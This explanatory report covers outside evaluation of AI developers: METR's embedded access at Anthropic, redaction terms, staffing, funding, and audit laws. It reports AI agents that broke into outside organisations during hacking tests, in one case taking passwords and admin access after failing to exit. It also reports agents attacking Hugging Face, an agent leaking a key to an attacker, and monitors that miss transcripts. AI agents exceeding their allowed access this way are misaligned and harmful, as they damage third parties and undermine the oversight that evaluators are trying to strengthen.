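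These terms weren't yet standard at Anthropic in October, when it could still have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. They had arranged the review before Anthropic announced its new policy on independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. The public has had no new assessment of whether agents at all four companies could start a rogue deployment, although METR warned in May that the limits on such a deployment might not hold for long.

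METR now proposes to divide such assessments into three parts. The first, alignment, would cover a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. The second, control, would cover whether agents could get away with serious harm. Together, these two parts largely cover means, motive and opportunity. The third would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's progress, which could also help METR decide how soon to repeat the other two.

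## Evaluators placed inside the company

For each of its assessments, METR has had to negotiate what a company would show it and what it could publish. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much closer arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI developers to slow the rate at which their models improve. The first step in his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on a developer's premises and systems with access close to an employee's. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

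Neither promise specified what evaluators would see or who would decide what was too confidential to publish. In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, but was still working out what access Faculty would have and how it would report its findings. Anthropic gave more detail on 15 October in a post, *An update on independent evaluators*, which announced that six METR employees were working inside the company.

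### What METR's team can see

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the hardware includes work laptops. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

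The main advantage of such access is that evaluators can find things they didn't know to ask for. At OpenAI, Greenblatt's team had to rely on staff to find and hand over each batch of transcripts. Suppose a company claims that its monitor covers all of its riskiest work. An outside evaluator checking this claim would receive a coverage figure and perhaps a description of how staff calculated it. An embedded evaluator could read the monitoring team's internal discussions, notice an engineer's complaint that the monitor had been skipping very long transcripts since August, and talk to the engineer.

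But METR's access is compared with that of Anthropic's own risk staff, so if Anthropic keeps some information from those staff, METR's team presumably won't see it either.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on customer data protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations, but it also makes Claude's behavior with customers much harder to study than its behavior in Anthropic's own work and tests.

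Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers. Any company would insist on this exception, but it could matter a lot after an incident. A lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* argues that prosecutors must investigate if a company attacked by AI agents files a criminal complaint. A developer facing that possibility will involve its lawyers early and may send them some of its frankest writing about what went wrong. Privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so METR should still be able to read the transcripts and logs, but it could lose access to the company's own account of who knew about a problem and when.

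Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. An investigator can usually tell whether an agent lied without knowing how its layers are connected. But if a new design let a model reason more in internal computations and less in written text, monitors that read the chain of thought would become less useful. METR would need to know at least that the design had changed this way, and it can't ask for an exception unless someone tells it there is a reason to.

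### What METR can publish

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories that the two organizations defined in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as examples. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

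On paper, these terms are much better than those METR had for other work published in the same few weeks.

| METR's work | Control over publication | What the company could remove | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's monitors, with Redwood | METR agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic could veto the review | Any part of it | METR reported that there were none |
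| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | METR was able to share its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Its objections, without the removed content |

The assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows why the exact categories matter. Anthropic described its extensive redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended them, said that this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. So the redactions don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower powers. But Anthropic also regards details of its training and computing power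 as trade secrets. If one of the agreed categories covers them, an embedded evaluator's report on the same subject could lose much of the same evidence.

METR's right to object should discourage unnecessary redactions. Suppose Anthropic removes two paragraphs about how an agent got past a monitor. METR could write that the missing paragraphs describe a weakness in a safeguard, that readers need them to judge the risk, and that it considers the redaction unjustified. Readers would still lack the details, but they would know not to take the rest of the report as reassurance about that safeguard.

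METR found some redactions in its November assessment hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to remove, so it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Its embedded team could do the same. METR also has to be willing to contest redactions. It contested few in the four-company assessment, where it worried that companies might leave.

### Three tiers of evaluator

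Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | None reported |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

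SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. METR leaves these chapters to others, so outside scrutiny of one of the most dangerous uses of Anthropic's models currently comes from SecureBio.

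Anthropic's reason for the lowest tier is that new evaluators are still learning how its models work and establishing a working relationship with the company. But Anthropic could correct a new evaluator's mistakes by commenting on a draft. With a right to redact, it could also remove details that could help someone build a biological weapon. It doesn't need a veto or a right of approval to do either.

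The system also gives evaluators in the lowest tier a reason to please Anthropic, since the company decides who moves up. SecureBio may be unaffected, but it would still be better if Anthropic published the criteria for promotion, such as completing one review without leaking confidential information, so that evaluators could be confident that criticism wouldn't count against them.

Faculty's work will include evaluating models, trying to break their safeguards, and assessing whether they behave as intended. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Press accounts of the October announcement don't place Faculty in a tier, but Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company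 that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

Faculty's parent company, Accenture, does business with Anthropic, which complicates Faculty's position. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations and public institutions.

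This arrangement fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own standards for evaluators. Anthropic says they need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can fail if a model only pretends to be aligned; independence; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. A harsh report from Faculty could damage Accenture's relationship with Anthropic, which is worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation, though a billion-dollar joint commitment doesn't prove that a company as large as Accenture depends on Anthropic.

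Faculty can still do useful work. If it finds a way to break a safeguard, Anthropic can reproduce the attack and fix the problem, and nobody has to trust Faculty's judgment. The conflict of interest matters more when Faculty reports that it found nothing wrong, because readers then have to trust that it looked hard. Anthropic should therefore describe such work as testing by a business partner, and use evaluators without commercial ties when it wants to reassure the public.

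### The argument over who controls the reports

Anthropic's October terms followed difficult negotiations. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, one person said.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic admits that it wants control over new evaluators' reports. They differ on whether it also wanted this control over previous evaluators' reports in early October, and outsiders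 can't settle that without seeing the drafts.

OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information while letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation fits that description. A week after Anthropic's announcement, though, CNA reported that METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions in their test of OpenAI's monitors that summer. OpenAI had agreed to the test before it promised editorial independence, so the terms don't break that promise, but they show that its standard practice had at least one important exception.

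Both companies worried that embedded staff could take valuable information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who spends months reading about a company's training methods can't forget them, and a single good idea could save a competitor months of work. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

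METR (2026) describes its existing protections for confidential information. For example, its researchers can see only transcripts from models they have permission to study, and most of its systems accept only approved devices. Working on Anthropic's laptops should reduce the risk further, because the material doesn't have to enter METR's systems. People can still remember what they see, so METR also keeps the embedded team separate from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

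This separation probably protects secrets better than an escort would, and it doesn't discourage employees from speaking openly. But it limits what the embedded team can tell the rest of METR. When METR tested Anthropic's monitors in early 2026, it could share a redacted version of the full report with some of its other staff. If the embedded team makes a mistake, METR's other experts may not see the evidence until publication, if at all. If the team discovers a weakness that OpenAI's systems are likely to have too, it may be unable to warn the METR researchers working at OpenAI. METR and Anthropic could agree in advance how to pass on urgent warnings that describe the weakness without revealing how Anthropic's systems work.

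The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, knowing how much reinforcement learning went into a model's training could help rivals, but it could also help readers judge how likely the model is to have learned to hide its reasoning. A company can remove the most worrying fact in a report while honestly believing that it is protecting a secret. Both companies also have a financial reason to want control. They are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public, and a critical report could hurt those plans even if it revealed no secrets.

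Evaluators want control over publication because they have little other protection. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often include such clauses in contracts, but almost everything important that an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a broad clause would in effect give the company a veto over publication.

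In September, evaluators published an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The right to publish doesn't fully protect evaluators from retaliation, because a company that can't block a report may still be able to end the arrangement a month later, answer requests more slowly or choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

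On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be transparent about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would let employees speak without a manager or an escort in the room. Prompt publication matters because a company that can't veto a report could still make it useless by delaying it. For example, a warning about a monitor is much less useful after the company has replaced both the monitor and the model it watches.

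Anthropic's terms meet some of these conditions. METR can publish without approval and has said that its report will describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Encouraging employees to talk to METR is a good start but doesn't guarantee that they can do so in private. Press accounts of the terms mention no deadline for Anthropic's redactions and no protection for METR if Anthropic dislikes a report. A fixed term of at least a year, with two weeks for Anthropic to review each report, would solve much of the problem.

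### METR's investigation of the Claude incidents

Before the embedded team was announced, METR had agreed to investigate Anthropic's most serious known incidents. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it was planning an independent review by METR. On 9 September, it announced the initial eight-week agreement, which covers all four break-ins by Claude models.

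METR will judge, among other things, whether Anthropic has ranked the incidents correctly. Anthropic says it is least concerned about the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally broken its target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to leave the exercise but couldn't. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, obtained a password from a file and gained administrator access. It collected more passwords, viewed one person's personal information and changed settings to make access easier.

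Anthropic found that the model had considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When staff questioned the model later, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. It never said the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party.

The repeated attempts to leave are good evidence that the model hadn't set out to cause harm. Its answers to Anthropic's questions are weaker evidence, because a model inclined to excuse its behaviour could give the same excuses afterwards. With access to the model, METR could rerun the exercise with a working exit and count how often the model takes it. If it almost always leaves, the missing exit was probably an important cause. METR could also make the machine's real owner more obvious and see whether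 the model stops. The attack on Hugging Face also began with agents that couldn't complete their tasks, so it would be useful to know how much of this behaviour disappears when agents can give up.

METR could also check whether Anthropic has missed other incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again.

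The search is impressive, but its first stage discarded about 98% of the transcripts. If METR read a random 3,000 of those and found no break-ins, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. That would still allow up to about 470,000 cases. Network logs would be a better check, because they record connections to outside systems even if the transcript doesn't mention an address. Some of these logs may belong to Irregular, the company that built all four exercises, so METR may also need its cooperation. METR should also recheck a sample of the second stage with a model other than Claude, since Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models.

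METR's investigation doesn't appear to include a fifth incident. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic said on 9 September that it planned to assess the transcripts from that test itself. This case would be worth adding to METR's investigation because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so Anthropic's explanation for the other four incidents, a misconfigured test environment, can't account for it.

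Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on 4 November. In late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the Claude incidents, but METR may still have published one, because the list also omitted its Hugging Face investigation. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed published on 5 November is part of a separate project, as The Indian Express notes.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

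OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to turn its promise into an arrangement. In September, it said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November, with METR and Apollo Research examining parts of its training.

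OpenAI gives each assessor a defined project, such as METR's search for misbehaviour in one large training run. Anthropic has given METR broader access and more freedom to decide what to examine. A defined project is easier to finish, and readers can see whether the assessor answered the question. But assessors may have to leave important evidence unexamined because it is outside the agreed scope, as METR and Redwood did when OpenAI's agents continued to compromise its infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting assessors follow a serious lead into other systems without a new agreement.

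Google and Meta have let METR examine their internal use of AI, but under terms that allowed them to withdraw silently. METR thanked both, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, for allowing more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous work. METR says xAI has given it model access and computing credit, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported Amodei's proposal. Google, Meta and xAI have also signed a White House accord that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. None of these steps commits the companies to giving outsiders the same access as an employee and letting them publish what they find.

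## Staff, money and security

If Google, Meta and xAI gave METR the access it has at Anthropic, METR would struggle to find people to use it. It had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026, and by October six people from METR were working inside Anthropic. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that a lack of talent rather than money was holding it back, according to Business Standard. She would ideally like a team many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays the same interview with Business Insider. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help.

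### Skills and pay

| Skill | Why assessors need it |
|---|---|
| Training large models | To judge whether a scorer, a dataset or a stage of training could have produced a behaviour |
| Agent engineering | To rerun incidents and build software that searches transcripts |
| Security forensics | To trace a break-in through server logs and preserve the evidence |
| Statistics | To estimate how much a sample or a monitor has missed |
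| Interviewing | To learn what the logs leave out, such as who switched off a monitor |
| Negotiation | To settle access, scope and redactions before the work starts |
| Writing for the public | To explain findings accurately, even after a company has removed some of the evidence |

Statisticians, interviewers and lawyers can come from other fields, and METR used an outside law firm for its four-company assessment. The first two skills are much scarcer because people learn them mainly by building frontier models and agents, and frontier AI companies want to keep the people who have them. There are more security specialists, but few of them know how training could lead a model to attack something.

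METR started advertising for such a person, a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, within days of publishing its Hugging Face report. METR wants someone who has investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, can follow an intruder through cloud systems, and understands how developers train models. Experience of formal accident investigation is only a bonus. The new employee would spend up to several weeks at a time working inside a developer, probably with one to four colleagues, so METR could probably hire a forensic expert who knows little about model training and pair that person with a colleague who understands it.

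The job pays $402,048 to $578,583 a year. METR once advertised a research job at $158,000 to $276,000, but its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in March, offered $285,548 to $503,116. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes an OpenAI safety researcher job paying $295,000 to $445,000. METR's salaries are no longer obviously lower than developers', at least for this kind of work. But a developer can offer shares that may become very valuable, which a nonprofit can't, and people who want to work on the newest models every day may prefer to work for a developer.

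Money has been easier to find than staff. In late 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times that total, though donors may pay it over several years. Its staff has grown much more slowly. METR had 30 people in April, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express. It had added only about five more by the summer.

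### The other assessors

METR can share the work with a few other organisations, but most of them do only part of it. Redwood Research supplied one person for each of METR's two projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and Apollo Research is due to place six researchers there. SecureBio covers biological risks, which few AI researchers could judge.

Faculty is part of Accenture, so it could probably grow faster than the nonprofits. That would help less with auditing Anthropic, which is Accenture's business partner. Governments can provide steady funding for the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart at NIST, the standards agency, but public pay scales make it hard for either to compete with salaries of $500,000.

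Assessors can save some engineering time by sharing tools. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Assessors still need people who can tell whether a result is right.

### How many people would it take?

The work done so far allows a rough estimate. Suppose five frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) each have two incidents a year that deserve a full investigation.

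| Assignment | Assumed team and length | Person-days each | Times a year per developer | Person-days a year per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a model before release | 3 people, 4 weeks | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Test of the monitors, including a retest of the fixes | 2 people, 4 weeks | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Audit of a large training run | 4 people, 12 weeks | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| Review of the developer's risk report | 2 people, 6 weeks | 60 | 2 | 120 |
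| Company-wide risk assessment | 5 people, 6 weeks | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Investigation of a serious incident | 4 people, 8 weeks | 160 | 2 | 320 |
| Total | | | | 1,300 |

Some of these assumptions have a basis in the cases. Four weeks for a model test matches the 20 business days in the European code of practice. The monitor tests took one or two people three weeks, without a retest. According to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the four-company assessment took three months, and the table's figure would correspond to ten people working for that long.

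The Hugging Face investigation took three people at most about 60 person-days, counting every working day from their arrival to publication. It did not cover training or the company's safeguards, so the table allows 160 person-days over eight weeks, the length of METR's initial agreement with Anthropic. The figure for training audits is a guess, since nobody appears to have completed one. The number of incidents is also a guess, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each disclosed at least one in 2026.

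Assessing five developers would take 6,500 person-days a year. A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, but assessors also have to build tools, train new colleagues and plan the next assignment. If they spend 60% of their time on assignments, each works about 130 days on them, so 50 assessors are needed, or ten per developer. With five serious incidents per developer instead of two, 68 would be needed. If every assignment took half as long as assumed, 25 would be enough.

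Even 50 people might be too few in a bad month, because incidents aren't spread evenly over time. In late July 2026, OpenAI needed investigators for the Hugging Face attack while two other people from METR and Redwood were testing its monitors, and Anthropic was finding break-ins of its own. METR's confidentiality rules also stop staff from moving freely between companies.

METR had about 35 employees in total, including operations and policy staff. If 20 of them were suited to assignments and it added five more every three months, it would need a year and a half to reach 50. It doesn't have to do everything alone, but it will have to turn down work for some time. METR says its evaluations aren't yet consistently large, reliable and fast enough to have a fixed role in regulation.

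### Can six people audit Anthropic?

In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a six-person team with an employee's access also gets an employee's volume of material, and will spend most of its time keeping up. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell would still rather have METR's team at Anthropic than not, but regards it as a pilot.

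The staffing estimate mostly supports this. Six assessors who each spend 130 days a year on assignments supply 780 person-days, or 60% of the total the table lists for one developer. They could do all the work only if they spent nearly every working day on assignments, which would leave almost no time to build tools or train replacements.

A team of six can test a few specific claims about a very large company quite well. It can read a random sample of transcripts instead of all of them, and AI models can do much of the first reading. If the team draws 3,000 transcripts at random and finds no misconduct in them, the same upper bound on the rate of misconduct holds whether the company has a million transcripts or a billion.

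Krell makes a better point when he says that security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, then present the result as assurance about the rest. A random sample avoids this within the records it covers, but it provides no evidence about systems the team never opened. METR could address this by publishing a list of the systems it didn't examine and choosing some of the next systems to examine at random. Anthropic could help by letting the team grow as its models become more capable, which is Krell's test of whether the company is serious.

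### Paying for the work

If each assessor costs $600,000 a year, including benefits, taxes and office space, 50 assessors cost $30 million a year. METR's $71 million would cover that for a little over two years if METR spent it on nothing else. Computing costs extra, and developers currently provide much of it free.

The free computing credits that Greenblatt and the two other investigators used at OpenAI were worth about $400,000, or about $22,000 per person per day. By comparison, a salary of $400,000 comes to about $1,800 per working day. An assessor who had to worry about losing the credits would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

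METR could remove some of this pressure by paying for the credits itself. Ten investigations a year at $400,000 each would cost $4 million, less than 6% of what it has raised. METR would find it harder to replace what developers don't sell, such as access to unreleased models, versions without safety filters and very high processing limits. In *METR DFIR Role*, a satirical commentary on METR's job advertisement, Ottenheimer (2026) writes that "Depth granted by the party under examination is depth on loan." That is true however an assessor pays its staff, so replacing the credits would reduce METR's dependence on developers but not end it.

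Philanthropy has let METR grow without taking developers' money, and donors can commit funds faster than governments. But donors can also lose interest, and a few large ones may shape which risks get attention. Public money would be steadier if it lasted beyond one government's term, and it would suit work that has to continue whether or not there has been a recent scandal.

A levy would make developers pay for assessments without letting each one choose and pay its own assessor. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a month in March 2026. A 0.1% levy on that would raise about $24 million a year from OpenAI alone, or 80% of the cost of the 50 assessors. A levy is probably the best long-term source of money for routine assessments, since the cost would grow with the industry. But it would need a law or a binding agreement, and it wouldn't produce trained people any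 faster. Three new government-funded institutes would at first hire mostly from METR, Apollo and each other.

### METR's own security

An assessor with access to several developers is an attractive target because someone who breaks into it might obtain secrets or unreleased models from all of them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in August. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either, but calls both near misses.

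In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, so for several days anyone on the internet could use the app. An attacker found it and asked an agent for the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models, and the agent provided it. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of METR's free credits over three weeks.

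METR didn't notice the theft because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing and produce strange error messages. The free credits that make METR dependent on developers also made the theft harder to see, because there was no bill to attract attention and no spending limit on the key.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might want access to frontier models. The hackers used agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a flaw that let outsiders query unpublished data. The database was meant to hold nothing sensitive, but it contained some outputs from restricted models. METR took the site's query tool offline after the warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher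 eventually found the flaw and told METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

METR had described its detailed protections in February, a month before the theft. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, checks new employees' backgrounds and rehearses awkward questions with them. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. Outside experts test METR's security at least once a year.

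These barriers limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose server the attacker entered had no access to sensitive models. They were less effective in May, because someone had put sensitive data outside them. Ottenheimer mocks METR for advertising for security experts while a stolen key had gone unnoticed for three weeks. The criticism of its monitoring is fair, though METR did voluntarily disclose embarrassing details. It showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

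METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, added spending alerts where it could and hired a security lead. In its job post *Chief Information Security Officer*, METR seeks someone to run a dedicated security team, and expects growing pressure from outsiders and from "internal agents". The pay is the same as for the forensics job. A team of five at $600,000 each would cost $3 million a year. METR can afford that, but a new assessor with ten employees might not be able to. Small assessors may do better to work on the developer's own devices, as METR's team does at Anthropic, though the developer could then shut them out more easily.

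### Tests that reached real companies

Assessors can also cause harm through the tests they run. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills for developers, built the exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 test runs, according to figures quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The two victims that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, and might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records.

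Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular was running, according to a news item shared by Willison (2026). In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI and Meta disclosed.

Tests by one firm, Irregular, led to incidents involving models from four developers. That alone doesn't prove Irregular was unusually careless, because a firm that runs more hacking tests will have more accidents. But developers who rely on the same tester can all suffer from the same mistake, and each may assume another has checked the set-up. Irregular is conducting its own investigation of the Claude cases.

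Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so an assessor that ran 100,000 similar tests a year with equally weak isolation should expect about two incidents a year. The true rate was somewhat higher, because Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. METR says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but the incident Anthropic missed is a good reason not to rely on a first scan.

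Publicly owned testers face this danger too. During one of the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Testers can't always disconnect a model from the internet, because it may behave differently in a simulated one.

For most hacking exercises, an assessor can block all outside connections and check the block from a separate machine before each batch of runs. If a test needs the internet, the assessor can allow only approved addresses, or have someone with the power to stop the run watch the traffic live. The assessor should also agree beforehand who will warn anyone the agent reaches.

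## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave METR and other assessors access during 2026, as no American law required it. By the end of the year, six companies had promised the White House that they would hire external auditors, Illinois had made annual audits compulsory from 2028, and the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models itself.

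A law can require a developer to report an incident or to let outsiders investigate it. Most of the new rules require reports, and few give outsiders a right to evidence. In a report, the company tells an authority in its own words what happened, perhaps in a single paragraph. By contrast, Greenblatt's team needed about 1,300 transcripts, three visits and interviews with nine researchers to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

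Four instruments provide for outside assessment of the developers themselves:

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo assessment | The six companies that signed | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, if the Commission decides to evaluate them | Companies that signed, for their riskiest models |
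| Who chooses the assessor | The company | The company | The Commission | The company |
| Guaranteed access | None specified | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Documents, the model and source code, on request | Enough access, information and time for the tests |
| What the public sees | Nothing required | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing required | Summaries of the company's own reports, where necessary |
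| What follows a bad finding | A board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem | No automatic penalty, but the attorney general can seek fines for violations | Possible fines, or orders to restrict or withdraw the model | The company has to take it into account when it assesses the risk |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers". Each company will set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

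The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is closer to METR's tests of the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI than to an audit of training or an investigation of an incident. But METR's testers could read code and interview engineers, while the accord does not guarantee an auditor any access. A company could keep its promise by giving its auditor only a written description of the monitor and two days to review it.

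National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, sets no technical standards for the audits, and provides for no penalties or supervising agency. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic, suggesting that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish companies that break a public promise. That might work against a company that hired no auditor, but it would be much harder against one that hired a weak auditor, because the accord contains so few commitments about the quality of the work.

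The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "aim" to have the board committees meet by then too. An auditor hired on time could start a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls it is auditing. Four weeks is also little time for six companies to find competent auditors when METR already has more requests than it can handle.

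### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any other state on outside audits. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including the risk that models it uses internally will get around its oversight. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed this framework and met the related publication duties.

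Because the developer writes the framework, a company can pass an audit by keeping weak commitments. For example, if the framework promises that staff will review serious monitoring alerts within five days and they always do, the company passes, even though an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, so a good auditor could point this out.

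The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. Read literally, the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company reported its incidents. This is odd, because a federal law can substitute for the Illinois Act only if it also requires audits of incident reporting.

A developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It's unclear how the ban on financial interests would apply to Faculty, whose parent company is a business partner of Anthropic but might not own any part of it.

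The auditor is entitled to all "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. These could include transcripts or scorer code if the framework includes claims about them, but the audit provisions don't mention running the models or interviewing staff. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it even harder than Greenblatt's team did to recheck evidence later.

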